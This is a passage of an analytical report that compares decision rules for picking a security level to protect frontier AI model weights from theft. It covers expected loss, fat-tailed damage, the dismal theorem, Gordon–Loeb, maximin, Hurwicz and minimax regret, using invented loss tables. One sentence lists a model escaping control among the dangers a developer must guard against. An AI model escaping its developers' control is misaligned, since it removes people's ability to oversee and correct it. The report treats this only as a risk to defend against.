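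The comparison overstates the case for SL4, because in the worked table SL4 lowers the theft probability by only 0.05 in A and 0.1 in B. If the reduction were 0.1 at every size of damage, mean damage would have to reach $50 billion for expected loss to favor SL4. A tail exponent of 0.5 would give that mean if damage were capped at $650 billion, but an exponent of 1 would not give it at any realistic cap.

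A developer is unlikely to learn the exponent from experience. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compares two forecasts of global warming, one using a fat-tailed Pareto distribution and the other a thin-tailed exponential one. Both give about a 10 per cent chance of warming above 4.5°C. The chances of exceeding 6°C are still similar, at 7.5 and 5 per cent. But the chance of exceeding 20°C is 1.7 per cent in the fat-tailed forecast and 0.0045 per cent in the thin-tailed one, nearly 400 times lower. Data on ordinary outcomes would fit both forecasts. Pindyck knew of no data that could distinguish between them for the climate, and there is even less evidence for stolen models.

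### When the average becomes infinite

Climate economists have argued at length about whether expected loss is useful in such cases. The argument began with Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), which proved a result he called the dismal theorem. The Pareto example assumed a fat tail, but the theorem derives one from ignorance about the risk, even when the underlying risk has a thin tail.

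The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Future consumption, after subtracting the damage from climate change, is uncertain. People value an extra unit of consumption more when they have less, so the model uses a standard formula for that value, *c^(−η)*, where *c* is consumption as a fraction of today's and *η* measures aversion to risk. If *η* is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to 1 per cent of today's. The model is used to calculate how much present consumption people would give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future.

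If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. An extra unit would be enormously valuable if consumption were very low, but the probability of such low consumption shrinks faster than the value grows. Weitzman then supposes that people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, so they must allow for it being larger than it has looked so far. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, so the expected value is infinite.

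More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough. The tail's exponent is the number of observations plus a term for prior knowledge, so the tail is fattest where people have the least experience.

To avoid the infinity, he sets a minimum level of consumption. He derives it from the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If that value is 100 times annual consumption and *η* is 2, the minimum is about 1 per cent of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, as it might be for the survival of civilization, the minimum is about 0.1 per cent. By the theorem, the amount people would give up grows without limit as this value increases, however much data they have.

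The result needs three assumptions. The value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. People must be uncertain about the spread, and their prior beliefs must not rule out very large values too firmly. The total damage must have no limit known in advance. Weitzman accepts that most risks fail the third assumption, since a loss confined to one part of a person's or a society's wealth can't exceed that part.

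### The dispute over the theorem

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many uncertain situations. He developed the objection in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), beginning with the value placed on extreme losses. Under the standard formula, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit the Earth, even one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them is extremely expensive. If the value of avoiding ruin is very large but finite, the expected loss is no longer infinite.

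Nordhaus's second point is that a fat tail alone does not make expected welfare infinite. In a simplified version of the theorem, he lets the probability density of very low consumption *c* shrink as *c^k*. Expected welfare is then finite whenever *k* + 2 is greater than *η*, the level of risk aversion. It is finite when *η* is 2.5 and *k* is 1.5, but infinite when *η* is 3.5 and *k* is 1. To see which case was more realistic, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Wars, revolutions and collapsing commodity prices had caused many severe falls, but the estimated Pareto exponent was about 4.2 for falls of more than 15 per cent and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent. He judged that people would have to be more risk-averse than they normally are for the theorem to hold.

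His third objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. The choice between two policies can be simple even when the expected loss is infinite. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they don't affect which policy to choose, because they add the same expected loss to each.

Weitzman (2009) replied to Nordhaus's critique the same year in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He conceded that anyone can remove the infinity by limiting the value of extra consumption or cutting off the distribution, but the result is a large finite number whose size depends on exactly where and how the analyst made the cut. He thought this sensitivity was the real problem, and he wanted economists to admit to it instead of offering policymakers precise answers. He didn't think a limit on temperature would settle the matter either, since the harm from a given temperature has no comparable limit.

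*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) gives an example of the difficulty. Americans appear to value a statistical life at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. If warming above 10°C would kill everyone and had a 1 in 20 chance of happening, each person should be willing to give up about ten years' income to prevent it. The paper calls this calculation easy to criticize and extraordinarily sensitive to its assumptions. For instance, accounting for how far off the warming is would lower the figure, and counting the loss of all future generations would raise it.

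Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to combine forecasts, which any developer that consults several teams will have to do. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of 22 studies to estimate the chance of extreme warming. Nordhaus pointed out that this is wrong if the studies are separate measurements of the same thing. Averaging the upper limit from a sample of 10 with that from a sample of 10,000 gives a figure that is far too high, because the large sample should get nearly all the weight. Weitzman answered that most climate scientists regard the studies as different models, any of which might be the right one, in which case more studies don't shrink the uncertainty in the same way.

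AI forecasts look more like the second case, since teams differ mainly in which trends they trust. If one team puts the chance of C at 0.5 per cent and another at 8 per cent, and the developer finds them equally credible, its own probability is the average, 4.25 per cent, and SL4 has the lowest expected loss. A developer that can't decide how much weight to give each team has a reason to consider the rules for a range of probabilities, which are covered later.

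### What carries over to the loss table

The dismal theorem does not apply to the worked table, which has three outcomes and a largest loss, so every average is finite. The table also values each dollar of damage equally, but using the climate model's formula instead would make little difference for most of the damages discussed here. With *η* at 2, a loss of 10 per cent of the world's consumption counts for about 11 per cent more than its dollar value. A loss of half counts for twice its dollar value, and a loss of 99 per cent for a hundred times. The theorem depends on losses near 99 per cent. For it to matter here, a developer would have to believe that the theft of a model could destroy most of what humanity consumes, which some people think possible and others regard as fanciful.

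The reply about sensitivity also applies here. The table is bounded only because someone entered $400 billion in its last column, and raising that number to $36 trillion moves the selected level from SL3 through SL4 to SL5. The cap has the same effect in the Pareto version. With an exponent of 0.5, minimizing expected loss means choosing SL4 over SL3 if the cap is above about $46 billion. It means choosing SL5 over SL4 if the cap is above about $33 trillion, assuming SL5 reduces the theft probability by a further 0.15, as it does in outcome C. Nobody has a good argument for choosing one cap over another across most of that range.

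Nordhaus offers a practical test for whether a decision has this problem. He imagines officials deciding how far from a geological fault people may build. They plan first for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the safe distance soon stops changing, they can ignore anything rarer. If it keeps growing, the calculation has no stable answer. A developer can run the same test by raising the cap tenfold at a time. With an exponent of 1.5, SL3 remains the choice at every cap. With an exponent of 1, SL3 remains the choice for caps up to $99 trillion, so the developer can ignore the tail unless it thinks a theft could do more harm than that. With an exponent of 0.5, the choice keeps changing as the cap rises.

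Uncertainty about the exponent favours the higher security level. Suppose the developer thinks exponents of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely. The average of the two means passes $12.5 billion at a cap of about $134 billion. Above that cap, SL4 is worth its cost even though the developer sees an even chance that it is a waste of money. Weitzman argues more generally that a policymaker who gives equal credence to his fat-tailed model and a rival's thin-tailed one should lean towards the fat-tailed model, because wrongly dismissing it does far more harm.

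The objection about policy is the most useful one for choosing a security level, because the choice depends on how much damage a higher level would prevent, and a higher level may be least effective against the most damaging thefts. This would be true if the pessimists among RAND's experts were right about top-priority state operations. Suppose the exponent is again 0.5, but SL4 makes no difference to thefts that would do more than $100 billion of damage. Smaller thefts then contribute $9 billion to the mean damage, and SL4 prevents 0.4 of that, or $3.6 billion. This is less than SL4's extra cost of $5 billion, and raising the cap doesn't change the result. A fat tail is therefore an argument for a higher level only if that level stops the attackers in the tail.

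Pindyck also warns against treating the fatness of the tail as decisive. Once he limits the value of extra consumption, the thin-tailed forecast can justify more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one, because the whole distribution matters and the thin-tailed forecast's higher probability of moderate outcomes can outweigh its missing extremes. Similarly, an exponential distribution of damage with a mean of $15 billion justifies SL4 here, while a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 and a cap of $1 trillion does not, although the chance of damage above $400 billion is less than 1 in 100 billion under the exponential distribution and 1 in 400 under the Pareto.

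He also points out that money spent on avoiding one catastrophe is not available for avoiding others. If society faced 12 catastrophes and would pay 10 per cent of its income to avoid each one on its own, it could not pay 120 per cent to avoid them all. A developer likewise has to protect against theft, misuse by users, and the model escaping control. A $60 billion security level that looks justified when theft is considered alone may not be justified once the developer also has to pay for protection against the other dangers.

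A developer that waits to learn more cannot undo a theft that happens in the meantime. Weitzman made a similar point about climate change. Critics of his theorem relied on correcting course later, and he replied that about 35 per cent of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 100 years.

### The Gordon–Loeb limit on security spending

Companies that protect ordinary data face a milder version of the same choice, and a well-known rule of thumb for it comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). In the paper's model, a company holds information whose theft would cost it *L*. Without further protection, thieves succeed with probability *v*, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* on security lowers that probability, but each dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents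 exactly one dollar of expected loss.

For two broad families of curves relating spending to the chance of theft, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37 per cent. To see where this limit comes from in a simple case, suppose that spending *z* reduces the probability of theft from *v* to *v·e^(−rz)*, where *r* measures how effective the spending is. If a theft would cause a loss *L*, the total expected cost is *z + vL·e^(−rz)*, which is lowest when *z = ln(rvL)/r*. As a share of the expected loss without spending, *vL*, this amount is *ln(y)/y*, where *y = rvL*. The share is small when security is ineffective, because little is worth buying, and also when it is very effective, because a little is enough. It peaks at 1/*e*, when *y = e*.

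The limit at first gives the same result as before when applied to the worked table. The expected loss from theft at SL2 is $5.9 billion, so the limit is 37 per cent of that, or about $2.2 billion. SL3 costs $1 billion more than SL2, which is within the limit, while SL4 costs $6 billion more, which is not.

But the agreement ends if the chance of C rises to 3 per cent, with B still at 9 per cent. The expected loss at SL2 is then about $12.3 billion and the limit about $4.5 billion. A developer that followed the limit would rule out SL4 and choose SL3. Yet the expected loss is $9.1 billion at SL3 and $8.8 billion at SL4, so SL4 is the better level even though it costs almost half of the loss it is meant to reduce. The limit fails because it is based on the assumption that a company can buy any amount of security. Here the developer has only a few levels to choose from, and none costs between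 $1 billion and $6 billion.

Diminishing returns are also doubtful when the attacker is a state. If a capable state can get through anything short of a nearly complete defence, spending achieves almost nothing until the defence is nearly complete. Suppose that in outcome C the theft probability stayed at 0.8 until the developer had spent $200 billion, then dropped to 0.05. Spending that amount, 62.5 per cent of the original expected loss, would be well worth it because it would reduce the expected damage from $320 billion to $20 billion. A developer that stopped at 37 per cent would have spent $118 billion without reducing the expected damage.

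A fat tail also removes the limit on spending, which is 37 per cent of the expected damage. If the expected damage is infinite, so is the limit. If the expected damage is finite only because of a cap, the limit is as arbitrary as the cap.

Finally, the same forecast and rule lead to SL3 if everyone's losses are counted, but to SL2 if the developer paying for the security counts only its own. In the private version of the loss table, the developer bears a tenth of the damage in B and C. Its expected loss at SL2 is $1.4 billion and the limit is about $0.5 billion, which rules out even SL3. The full calculation gives the same result, since the expected private loss at SL3 is about $1.5 billion.

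## Choosing by the worst case with Wald's maximin rule

The maximin rule needs no probabilities for the training outcomes. The developer finds the largest loss in each row of the table and chooses the level where that loss is smallest. In the worked example, with its invented figures, every level does worst in outcome C:

| Level | Largest loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| SL2 | 320 |
| SL3 | 241 |
| SL4 | 86 |
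| SL5 | **80** |

The maximin rule selects SL5. Compared with SL4, SL5 saves $6 billion in C but costs about $54 billion more in A and $52 billion more in B. Minimizing expected loss selects SL3 from the same table, so switching to maximin raises the protection cost from $1 billion to $60 billion.

Maximin favours SL5 by a small margin. It would favour SL4 if the damage in C were between $15 billion and the break-even figure of $360 billion found earlier. It would also favour SL4 if SL4 cut the probability of theft in C to below 18.5 per cent instead of 20 per cent, or if SL5 cost more than $66 billion. Nobody can estimate any of these inputs that precisely. A developer that uses maximin doesn't have to estimate the chance of C, but its choice still depends on numbers that are just as uncertain.

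### Wald's game against Nature

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, developed the rule for statistical problems, such as deciding whether to accept a batch of manufactured goods after testing only some of them. The inspector doesn't know what share of the batch is defective, but can calculate the *risk* of a testing procedure for each possible share. The risk is the average loss from wrong decisions plus the cost of the tests. The rule is to choose the procedure whose largest risk is smallest. Wald thought this reasonable, in general, when probabilities for the unknown quantity don't exist or the person deciding doesn't know them. He called the rule "minimax" because he worked with losses. It is called "maximin" when applied to gains, because it then maximizes the minimum gain.

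Each cell in the loss table resembles Wald's risk because it already averages over whether a theft succeeds. Suppose the developer also distrusted the theft probabilities and split each column in two, as described earlier. The largest loss at each level would then be $400 billion plus the protection cost, which comes to $400 billion at SL2, $401 billion at SL3, $406 billion at SL4 and $460 billion at SL5. Maximin would select SL2, the weakest protection, because theft remains possible at every level and spending on security only adds to the worst case. A developer can use the rule to choose a security level only if it trusts some estimate of how much each level reduces the chance of theft.

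Wald also showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax choice minimizes average loss for some set of probabilities, which he called the least favourable. In the worked example, these probabilities give C a 100 per cent chance. A developer that follows maximin therefore makes the same choice as one that is certain its run will produce a model able to automate AI research.

Wald justified this pessimism by comparing the decision to a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The experimenter chooses a procedure, and Nature chooses the true state of the world. He conceded that we can hardly say Nature wishes to maximize the experimenter's loss, but because the experimenter doesn't know what Nature has chosen, he found it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did.

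### The thief and the training run

A thief, unlike Nature, is an opponent who can study the defences before choosing where to attack. Suppose there are three ways to steal a model's weights, with success chances of 10, 20 and 60 per cent. A thief who knows the defences will take the third route, so 60 per cent is a better estimate for the developer's table than the average of 30 per cent. If the developer then cuts the chance on that route to 15 per cent, the thief will switch to the second route and succeed 20 per cent of the time.

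Game theory gives another reason to plan for the worst case against an opponent. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss and each has a finite number of options, both sides have a minimax strategy, which may involve choosing at random. Wald notes that if both use these strategies, neither can do better by learning the other's plan, which is useful to a developer whose security plans may leak.

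No opponent chooses the training outcome, and poor security doesn't make the model itself more dangerous, so pessimism about thieves doesn't justify pessimism about the training run. Suppose the developer doubles every theft probability in the worked example's table, up to a maximum of 100 per cent, but keeps the forecast of 90, 9 and 1 per cent for A, B and C. The expected loss is then $6.8 billion at SL3 and $8.5 billion at SL4, so SL3 remains the best level. Maximin selects SL5 because it ignores how unlikely C is.

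Even a real thief may not be trying to do the defender the most harm. Criminals want money, and a state may want a model for its own research. Security games, a branch of game theory used to plan guards and patrols, allow for this by giving the attacker its own payoffs. The defender moves first, then the attacker sees the defences and picks the target that is best for itself.

In an invented example, a criminal group can try to steal one of two models. The first could be used to attack power grids, causing $40 billion of damage, but the group could sell it for only $10 million. The second would cause $5 billion of damage, mostly through fraud, and earn the group $200 million. An attempt succeeds half the time, or 10 per cent of the time if the model has extra protection. The developer can afford extra protection for only one model.

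Maximin would protect the first model, which limits the expected damage to at most $4 billion whichever model the group targets. But the group would target the second, where the expected damage is $2.5 billion. If the developer protected the second model instead, the group would still target it, since a 10 per cent chance of $200 million is worth more than a 50 per cent chance of $10 million. The expected damage would then fall to $0.5 billion.

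Protecting the second model further could increase the expected damage. If the chance of stealing it fell below 2.5 per cent, the group would turn to the first model, and the expected damage would jump to $20 billion. The figure would also be $20 billion if the developer had misjudged the group and it actually wanted to attack power grids. A developer can therefore do better than maximin if it understands its attackers, but has a reason to choose the worst-case plan if it is guessing at their motives.

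### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known criticism of maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), a review of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it, and argued that they would judge each arrangement by how it treats the worst-off. Harsanyi replied that sensible people don't make decisions that way.

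In his example, someone living in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, which would require a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, while the worst outcome of staying is a poor job. Maximin therefore requires staying in New York, however small the chance of a crash and however much better the Chicago job. He adds that, by the same reasoning, you could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

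He attributes the problem to a lack of continuity, because the choice depends entirely on an unfavourable outcome, no matter how small its probability becomes. The worked table has the same defect. If the chance of C were one in a billion, choosing SL5 over SL4 would save an average of $6 through its advantage in C, at a cost of about $54 billion. Maximin would still select SL5, as it would at any probability above zero. But if the developer decided that C was impossible and deleted the column, the largest losses would be $20 billion, $9 billion, $10 billion and $62 billion, and the rule would select SL3, two levels lower.

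Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible results, but only where maximizing expected utility would do about as well. His argument is persuasive when people have good probabilities, as they do for flights, but less so for a frontier training run, where the developer may have no probability it trusts. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had also insisted that his principle of fairness and the rule for choice under uncertainty were "two very different things", so Harsanyi's objection to the rule doesn't settle the argument about justice.

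### Postponing the run

Harsanyi's joke about crossing the street raises the worry that a developer using maximin would never train anything. We can test this by adding a row for postponing the run, with an invented loss of $50 billion in every outcome. That is about nine times the $5.4 billion estimated earlier for a year's delay at a one-gigawatt site, because it also allows for the developer falling behind competitors and users waiting longer for benefits.

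Postponement is better than SL5 in all three columns, so SL5 can be ruled out under any decision rule. Maximin then selects postponement because its largest loss is $50 billion, against $86 billion for SL4. Compared with SL4, postponing saves $36 billion in C but costs $44 billion more in A and $40 billion more in B. With the chance of B held at 9 per cent, a developer minimizing expected loss would postpone only if the chance of C exceeded about 55 per cent.

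Critics often accuse precautionary rules of causing paralysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the charge mainly to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who in 2005 made it against a principle requiring regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. Regulation also creates risks, so the principle would forbid both regulating and not regulating. Maximin avoids this contradiction because it compares the sizes of the worst losses, so it always gives an answer, though that answer may be to wait.

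The developer could keep postponing for a long time. If the table is the same next year, maximin will select postponement again, at a cost of another $50 billion. After two postponements the developer will have lost $100 billion, more than the most it could have lost by training at SL5 from the start.

A developer can avoid this trap by comparing complete plans. If nothing changes during the delay, postponing once and then training at SL5 has a largest loss of $130 billion, compared with $80 billion for training at SL5 now. Under maximin, postponement is worthwhile only if the delay brings the later run's largest loss below $30 billion. For instance, if the developer used the time to improve SL4 until it cut the theft probability in C to 5 per cent at no extra cost, the later run's largest loss would be $26 billion.

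The postponement row also depends on the assumption that nothing terrible can happen while the developer waits. Harsanyi makes a similar assumption when he sets the chance of dying in New York at zero. If he had allowed for fatal accidents there, death would be the worst outcome of both jobs, and maximin would no longer favour New York.

Suppose instead that outcome C includes the careless rival from the earlier example, whose model thieves have a 0.8 chance of stealing whatever the developer does. The largest losses are then:

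| Option | Largest loss with a careless rival ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| SL2 | 384 |
| SL3 | 369 |
| SL4 | **342** |
| SL5 | 384 |
| Postpone | 370 |

Maximin now selects SL4. Postponing would prevent only $16 billion of the expected theft damage at SL4 and would cost $44 billion more. Maximin selects postponing when the values in the table assume that postponing is safe, but a developer that expects its rivals to continue should not make that assumption.

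### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin for a narrower range of cases, adapting conditions Rawls suggested. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, retells Gardiner's example of two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, you should take the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions that together make such a choice reasonable. These conditions support choosing SL4 over SL3 more than they support choosing SL5 over SL4.

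*The probabilities can't be known, or estimates of them are extremely unreliable.* The choice of a default level partly meets this condition. Developers can't reliably tell a 1 per cent chance of C from a 3 per cent chance, but they may often be able to give a range, a situation Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. If every credible forecast put the chance of C between 3 and 8 per cent, and B stayed at 9 per cent, SL4 would have the lowest expected loss throughout the range, and the developer wouldn't need maximin.

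*The decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.* A developer that chooses SL5 over SL4 gives up about $54 billion in A, a sum that is hard to call unimportant. A developer that chooses SL4 over SL3 gives up $4.9 billion in A and $1 billion in B to save $155 billion in C. A large company or a government might well care little about the first two sums by comparison.

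*The rejected options have unacceptable outcomes.* The theft of a model that can automate AI research may well be unacceptable. In C, thieves have a 60 per cent chance of getting one at SL3, 20 per cent at SL4 and 5 per cent at SL5. If any chance of this theft is unacceptable, the developer must reject every level and not train the model. If a low enough chance is acceptable, the developer has to decide why 5 per cent is low enough and 20 per cent is not. The condition clearly counts against SL2 and SL3, but using it to choose between SL4 and SL5 requires that further judgment.

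*The outcomes are realistic.* Outcome B is realistic, since OpenAI has already classified Astra as having critical cyber capabilities. Outcome C is realistic for a large run at the frontier but not for a small one using familiar methods. The developer must judge this carefully, because removing C changes maximin's choice from SL5 to SL3. Sunstein finds the condition puzzling, because anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already assigned it a probability, if only a very low one.

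The philosopher Greg Bognar has argued that Gardiner's principle is redundant, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Where the principle applies, he claims, people would reach the same decision by treating all outcomes as equally probable and maximizing expected utility. If each outcome in the worked table has a one-in-three chance, the expected loss is about $84 billion at SL3, $34 billion at SL4 and $67 billion at SL5. SL4 is therefore the choice, even if postponement is available and costs $50 billion.

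Equal probabilities are arbitrary, though, because they depend on how the developer divides up the outcomes. Splitting A into two kinds of ordinary model would lower the probability of C from a third to a quarter. The division hardly affects the choice in this example, since the developer would have to split A into at least 32 kinds before SL3 beat SL4. But the method still assigns C a far higher probability than most forecasters would, without evidence to support it.

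### Catastrophe with unknown probabilities

Sunstein's later paper is more sympathetic to maximin than his attack on the strong precautionary principle. Economists often object that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow the rule. He answers that this assumes the person knows the probabilities and ignores them, but in the hardest cases the probabilities are unknown. He agrees that the objection has force when people know that the probability of disaster lies within a low range. He thinks regulators rarely face completely unknown probabilities, but that they may with new technologies, including artificial intelligence.

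For such cases, Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and what people lose by avoiding it. He compares an option whose outcomes range from −5 to 10 with one whose outcomes range from −6 to 15. Maximin selects the first, but that makes sense only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters more than the difference between 10 and 15. It may matter more if the extra unit of harm is a matter of life and death. The decision-maker can compare the sizes of the gains and losses even without probabilities.

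The same comparison counts against SL5 in the worked example. Moving from SL3 to SL4 lowers the worst loss by 64 per cent for about $5 billion, while moving from SL4 to SL5 lowers the worst loss by 7 per cent and makes the best outcome almost ten times as expensive. Like Pindyck, Sunstein warns that spending on one catastrophe leaves less for other dangers, some of them much more likely. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. A default security level can fit this description, since a theft during training may happen before the developer has learned anything. But strong protection need not mean the strongest available, and on these figures SL4 is the better choice under his test.

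A cautious developer might instead choose the level least likely to end in catastrophe. If catastrophe means theft in C, this also selects SL5, which has the lowest theft probability there. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, examines a formal version of this idea, extending work by the philosopher Martin Peterson. This version treats two options as equally acceptable if they are equally likely to lead to catastrophe. But one of them may carry a lower chance of some lesser harm, so the rule conflicts with the modest principle that, other things being equal, it is better to make a bad outcome less likely. Stewart proves that the conflict remains even under deep uncertainty, when people can't assign exact probabilities or compare the value of every outcome.

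### Hurwicz's compromise

In a 1951 discussion paper, the economist Leonid Hurwicz offered a way to be less pessimistic without using probabilities. The decision-maker chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

*w × largest loss + (1 − w) × smallest loss*,

then picks the option with the lowest score. With *w* at 1 this is maximin. With *w* at 0 the decision-maker looks only at the best outcome, which in the worked table means choosing SL2.

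To compare SL3 with SL4, the developer needs only two differences. SL4's smallest loss is $4.9 billion higher, and its largest loss is $155 billion lower. The scores are equal when 4.9 × (1 − *w*) = 155 × *w*, which gives a weight of about 3.1 per cent. Doing the same for the other levels gives these ranges:

| Weight on the largest loss | Selected level |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.25% | SL2 |
| About 0.25% to 3.1% | SL3 |
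| About 3.1% to 90% | SL4 |
| Above about 90% | SL5 |

A developer has to be very optimistic to stop at SL3 and very pessimistic to choose SL5. If it can also postpone the run at a loss of $50 billion, it should choose SL4 when it puts a weight of about 3.1 to 55 per cent on the worst case, and postpone when the weight is higher.

The wide range for SL4 is reassuring, but the weight is hard to interpret. Every level has its smallest loss in A and its largest in C, so each score equals the expected loss if C has probability *w*, A has probability 1 − *w* and B has probability zero. A developer that picks 50 per cent because it sounds balanced is acting as if its run had an even chance of producing a model that can automate AI research. The developer can use Hurwicz's rule without believing that, but the rule provides no other way to choose the weight.

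The rule also ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose a theft in B did $400 billion of damage instead of $40 billion. SL4 would then replace SL3 as the level with the lowest expected loss under the original forecast. But no level's smallest or largest loss would change, so Hurwicz's rule would select the same level as before at every weight, and so would maximin.

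## Choosing by the largest regret with Savage's rule

Savage's minimax regret rule compares each security level with the one that would have been best for the outcome that occurred. The shortfall is the level's regret:

*regret = loss at the chosen level − lowest loss at any level for the same outcome*

In the worked example, whose figures are all invented, the lowest losses are $1 billion in A (at SL2), $9 billion in B (at SL3) and $80 billion in C (at SL5). Subtracting them from their columns gives the regrets, in billions of dollars:

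| Level | A: ordinary model | B: dangerous in non-state hands | C: can automate AI research | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 0 | 11 | 240 | 240 |
| SL3 | 0.2 | 0 | 161 | 161 |
| SL4 | 5.1 | 1 | 6 | **6** |
| SL5 | 59 | 53 | 0 | 59 |

The rule selects SL4, which isn't the best level for any of the three outcomes. But a developer that chose it would lose at most $6 billion more than one that knew the outcome in advance.

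### Counting excessive protection as an error

SL5 is the maximin choice because it loses $6 billion less than SL4 in C. The regret table includes that $6 billion as a regret for SL4, along with a $59 billion regret for SL5, which is the amount it would waste on an ordinary model. Under maximin, the cost of SL5 matters only as part of its $80 billion loss in C, so the waste on an ordinary model has no effect on the choice.

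Regret also leaves out losses that no security level can change. Suppose an ordinary model would cost investors $400 billion. That adds the same amount to every level's loss in A, so the regrets don't change. But A is now the worst outcome at every level, so maximin switches from SL5 to SL2, the cheapest level in A.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives one reason why infrastructure planners like regret, which is that it leaves out costs their decision can't affect. For example, British homes might one day run on hydrogen, and nobody can put a convincing probability on it. Under a worst-case rule, the cost of the hydrogen network could influence how many power stations to build, even though building them wouldn't change that cost.

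A further test compared both rules on randomly generated problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, with each cost drawn between 0 and 1. The worst-case rule gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. Minimizing expected cost would have given 0.325, so minimax regret came close to the lowest possible average without using the probabilities.

Assuming that the scenarios are equally likely makes Savage's rule look better than it is, however. Under the earlier forecast of 90, 9 and 1 per cent for A, B and C, the rule's choice, SL4, costs about $3 billion more on average than SL3. Harsanyi's objection to maximin applies here too, because Savage's rule would still select SL4 if the chance of C were one in a billion.

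### What would change the choice

If only the damage in C changes, the rule selects SL4 for any figure between about $25 billion and $753 billion. Above that, SL4's regret in C exceeds SL5's $59 billion regret in A, and the rule selects SL5. The example's $400 billion is well inside this range but close to the $360 billion at which maximin's choice changes. The theft probability at SL4 in C could also rise from 20 to about 33 per cent before the rule selected SL5.

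The cost of SL5 is a more serious uncertainty. If it fell from $60 billion to below $33.5 billion, the rule would select SL5. Sharing the cost of a secure building among five runs, as described earlier, would reduce SL5's cost to $12 billion per run. Its largest regret would then be $11 billion, against $54 billion for SL4. A developer that expects to reuse the building should therefore decide how to divide the building's cost among runs before applying the rule.

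Savage's rule still selects SL4 when the options include postponing the run at a loss of $50 billion, which maximin ranked above every security level. Postponing lowers the smallest loss in C to $50 billion, so SL4's regret there rises to $36 billion. But postponing has a regret of $49 billion in A, because the developer would have delayed an ordinary model for nothing. The choice of SL4 is less robust than before, since the rule would select postponement if it cost less than $43.5 billion or if the damage in C exceeded $465 billion.

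The damage in outcome B could be anything from zero to more than $2 trillion without changing the selected level, because SL4's largest regret is in C and SL5's is in A. Deleting C, however, would change the choice to SL3.

Anderson and Zachary found the same dependence on extremes in a real decision. In 2015 the operator of Britain's electricity system used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered five main scenarios and 14 variations, and weighed the cost of new capacity (£49,000 per megawatt) against the cost of power cuts (£17,000 per megawatt-hour). It recommended 47.8 gigawatts, and they showed that the two most extreme variations alone determined this figure. Changing the other 17 scenarios would not have affected the recommendation, provided none became more extreme than those two. The planners avoided arguing about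 probabilities but still had to decide which extremes to include, and the developer has the same problem with outcome C.

### From Savage to Manski

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, in an article on Wald's theory. He objected that maximin is "ultrapessimistic" and can lead people to act as if they knew nothing, however much evidence they collect (quoted in Manski 2019, *Econometrics For Decision Making*). For example, a doctor choosing between an old drug and a new one may be unable to rule out in advance that either would cure nobody. The worst case is then the same whatever a trial shows, so maximin gives her no reason to follow the results. Minimax regret gives her a reason, because it compares the drugs in the cases where one is better. When a trial gives each drug to the same number of patients, the rule comes close to choosing the drug with the better average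 result.

Savage later changed his mind, and by 1972 he counted minimax rules among the ill-founded statistical methods and preferred to work with personal probabilities. The economist Charles Manski has done much to revive regret as a guide to policy for people who have some evidence but no probabilities they trust. His lectures in *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2023) cover tuberculosis, COVID-19 drugs, income tax and climate policy.

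One of Manski's results concerns treatments that doctors already prescribe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of patients took a new drug and 70 per cent of them recovered, while the other 40 per cent took an old drug and half of them recovered. The doctors chose which drug each patient took, so the two groups may differ, and nobody knows how patients would have done on the other drug.

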